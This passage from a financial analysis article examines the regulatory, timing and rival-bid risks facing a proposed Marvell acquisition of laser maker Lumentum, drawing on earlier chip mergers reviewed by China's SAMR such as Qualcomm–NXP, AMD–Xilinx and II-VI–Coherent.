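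SAMR usually prefers to impose rules of conduct rather than require the sale of a business. The merged company may have to supply Chinese customers on fair terms, keep its products compatible with rivals' products, and sell its products separately instead of as a package. Jennifer Rie, a senior litigation analyst quoted by 金融界, expects regulators to approve the Marvell deal, possibly with conditions, but considers China the main risk to both approval and timing.

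Ehsan also mentions foreign-investment reviews, which concern national security rather than competition. Britain may conduct one, since Lumentum makes lasers at Caswell. British law requires government approval before a buyer takes control of companies that make certain semiconductors and photonic devices. An American buyer replacing an American owner should face fewer objections than a Chinese buyer would.

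### What happened to earlier deals

China delayed all five of these deals, and two never received its approval.

| Deal | Announced | Result | Time taken | China's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm–NXP | October 2016 | Abandoned, July 2018 | 21 months | No approval |
| AMD–Xilinx | October 2020 | Closed, February 2022 | 16 months | Approval with conditions |
| II-VI–Coherent | March 2021 | Closed, July 2022 | 15 months | Approval with conditions |
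| Intel–Tower | February 2022 | Abandoned, August 2023 | 18 months | No approval |
| Broadcom–VMware | May 2022 | Closed, November 2023 | 18 months | Approval with conditions |

These are well-known difficult cases, so they don't show that two in five chip mergers fail. Lumentum's purchase of NeoPhotonics, another maker of optical parts, went more smoothly. The deal needed Chinese antitrust approval to close, and Yole Group carried the companies' announcement that they had received it. The purchase took nine months, from November 2021 to August 2022, but the price was only about $0.9 billion.

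Qualcomm's failed purchase of NXP shows how politics can defeat a merger that most regulators accept. Qualcomm had approval from eight of the nine authorities it needed, including the European Commission, which required Qualcomm to keep its products compatible with competitors' for eight years. The ninth, China's SAMR, had not approved the deal when the final deadline passed in July 2018, while the United States and China were imposing tariffs on each other. China's government denied a connection with the trade dispute. SAMR issued no decision, so Qualcomm had no ruling to challenge.

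AMD's purchase of Xilinx is closer to Marvell's in structure. AMD, a processor maker, bought Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, entirely with shares at a fixed ratio. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions in June 2021. SAMR approved it only in January 2022, after AMD agreed to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms and not to force them to buy its products together with Xilinx's. AMD's share price rose sharply during the wait, so Xilinx's owners received shares worth much more than the original offer. Marvell's share price has so far fallen, which has reduced the value of its offer.

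II-VI and Coherent's products were related in a similar way to Marvell and Lumentum's. II-VI made optical parts for lasers, and Coherent made finished lasers that competed with those of some II-VI customers. China's antitrust regulator, SAMR, approved their merger in June 2022 on condition that the combined company keep supplying certain optical parts to other laser makers on fair terms. That condition is probably the best guide to what SAMR would want from Marvell.

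Such conditions would make the merger less useful to Marvell. A supply promise would limit its freedom to choose which customers get scarce lasers, and a ban on bundling would stop it from offering lasers first to Chinese customers that choose its DSPs. The conditions would do less harm to its plans for near-packaged and co-packaged optics, because it expects to sell those mainly to American hyperscalers.

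Conditions that SAMR attaches to a deal can also cause trouble after closing. SAMR approved Nvidia's purchase of the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers. The United States later banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. In September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions. If the United States restricted exports of advanced lasers or DSPs, Marvell could face the same conflict between American law and any supply promise it had made to China.

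### Why the companies allow so long

As of 2 November, Marvell and Lumentum expected to close the deal in the first half of 2028, 14 to 20 months after the announcement. They said only that closing depended on the votes, regulatory approval and other customary conditions. They did not mention China or explain why closing would take so long.

The Chinese review is the most likely reason the deal could take more than a year. The votes should take less than that, and even a thorough American or European review usually ends within about a year. The three completed deals in the table took 15 to 18 months, close to the middle of Marvell's original range. EconoTimes reported that by early December Marvell was aiming to finish by the end of 2027, which would take just under 14 months, faster than any deal in the table. Marvell may have had encouraging talks with regulators, or it may just have set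 an ambitious target.

A long review can also force the companies to file for American antitrust clearance again, because clearance lapses after a year if the deal hasn't closed. AMD and Xilinx had to refile for this reason. Marvell would have to as well if it received American clearance in early 2027 and China didn't approve the deal until 2028.

The final deadline should be later than the expected closing date. Companies often agree to extend it automatically when only regulatory approvals are missing. Lumentum's agreement with NeoPhotonics had such a provision, which could move the deadline into 2023. A deadline gives both sides a way out, but it also lets a regulator stop a deal without formally rejecting it, as happened to Qualcomm.

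Several merger arbitrage specialists put the chance of completion at about 50% in early November, 金融界 reports. Cabot Henderson of the brokerage JonesTrading said such a slow deal was hard to judge in a market that changes as fast as AI. The estimate comes from share prices, so it covers the risk of a failed vote as well as a regulatory veto. If Rie is right that approval is likely, 50% seems low unless investors also worry about the votes or the price gap partly reflects their dislike of Marvell's shares.

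### How another bidder could take Lumentum

A signed agreement doesn't guarantee a merger, and one of Lumentum's has failed before. On 19 January 2021, Lumentum agreed to buy Coherent, then an independent maker of industrial and scientific lasers, for about $5.7 billion, offering $100 in cash and 1.1851 Lumentum shares for each Coherent share. Within about three weeks, MKS Instruments, which makes equipment for chip factories, made a higher offer, and II-VI soon outbid both.

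Coherent's board had to consider these offers because its shareholders had not yet voted. In March, Lumentum signed a revised agreement that raised the cash portion to $175 a share. II-VI then raised its offer to $220 in cash plus 0.91 of its own shares per Coherent share, worth about $7 billion in total, and Lumentum declined to match it. Coherent ended its agreement with Lumentum on 25 March, paid it a $217.6 million termination fee and signed with II-VI the same day. II-VI later took the Coherent name and is now Lumentum's main American rival in InP lasers.

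The fee was nearly 4% of the price Lumentum originally offered, and it didn't stop II-VI. The $2.9 billion fee Lumentum would owe Marvell would add about $29 per diluted share to a rival's costs. A cash offer of $750 a share, 14% above the value of Marvell's offer in early December, would cost about $76 billion, or $79 billion with the fee. A large technology company could afford that, and its offer wouldn't lose value if share prices fell.

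Finding a suitable bidder is harder. Coherent is Lumentum's closest competitor in lasers, and Broadcom makes its own, so antitrust authorities would probably object more to either of them than to Marvell. Nvidia could pay in cash, but its rivals would object to its control of a scarce part, and it has less reason to buy Lumentum because Lumentum has already promised to supply it with lasers. If a hyperscaler made an offer, the other hyperscalers that buy from Lumentum would object for similar reasons. Marvell would probably also have the right to match a higher offer, as buyers usually do.

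By 5 December, nearly five weeks after the announcement, no rival bid or organized shareholder campaign against the deal had become public. Opponents often wait until a company sets the date of its shareholder meeting, so the lack of a campaign in December is weak evidence of how the vote will go. Once Lumentum's shareholders approve the merger, its board will normally lose the right to accept a better offer from a rival, even if regulators need another year to decide on Marvell's.
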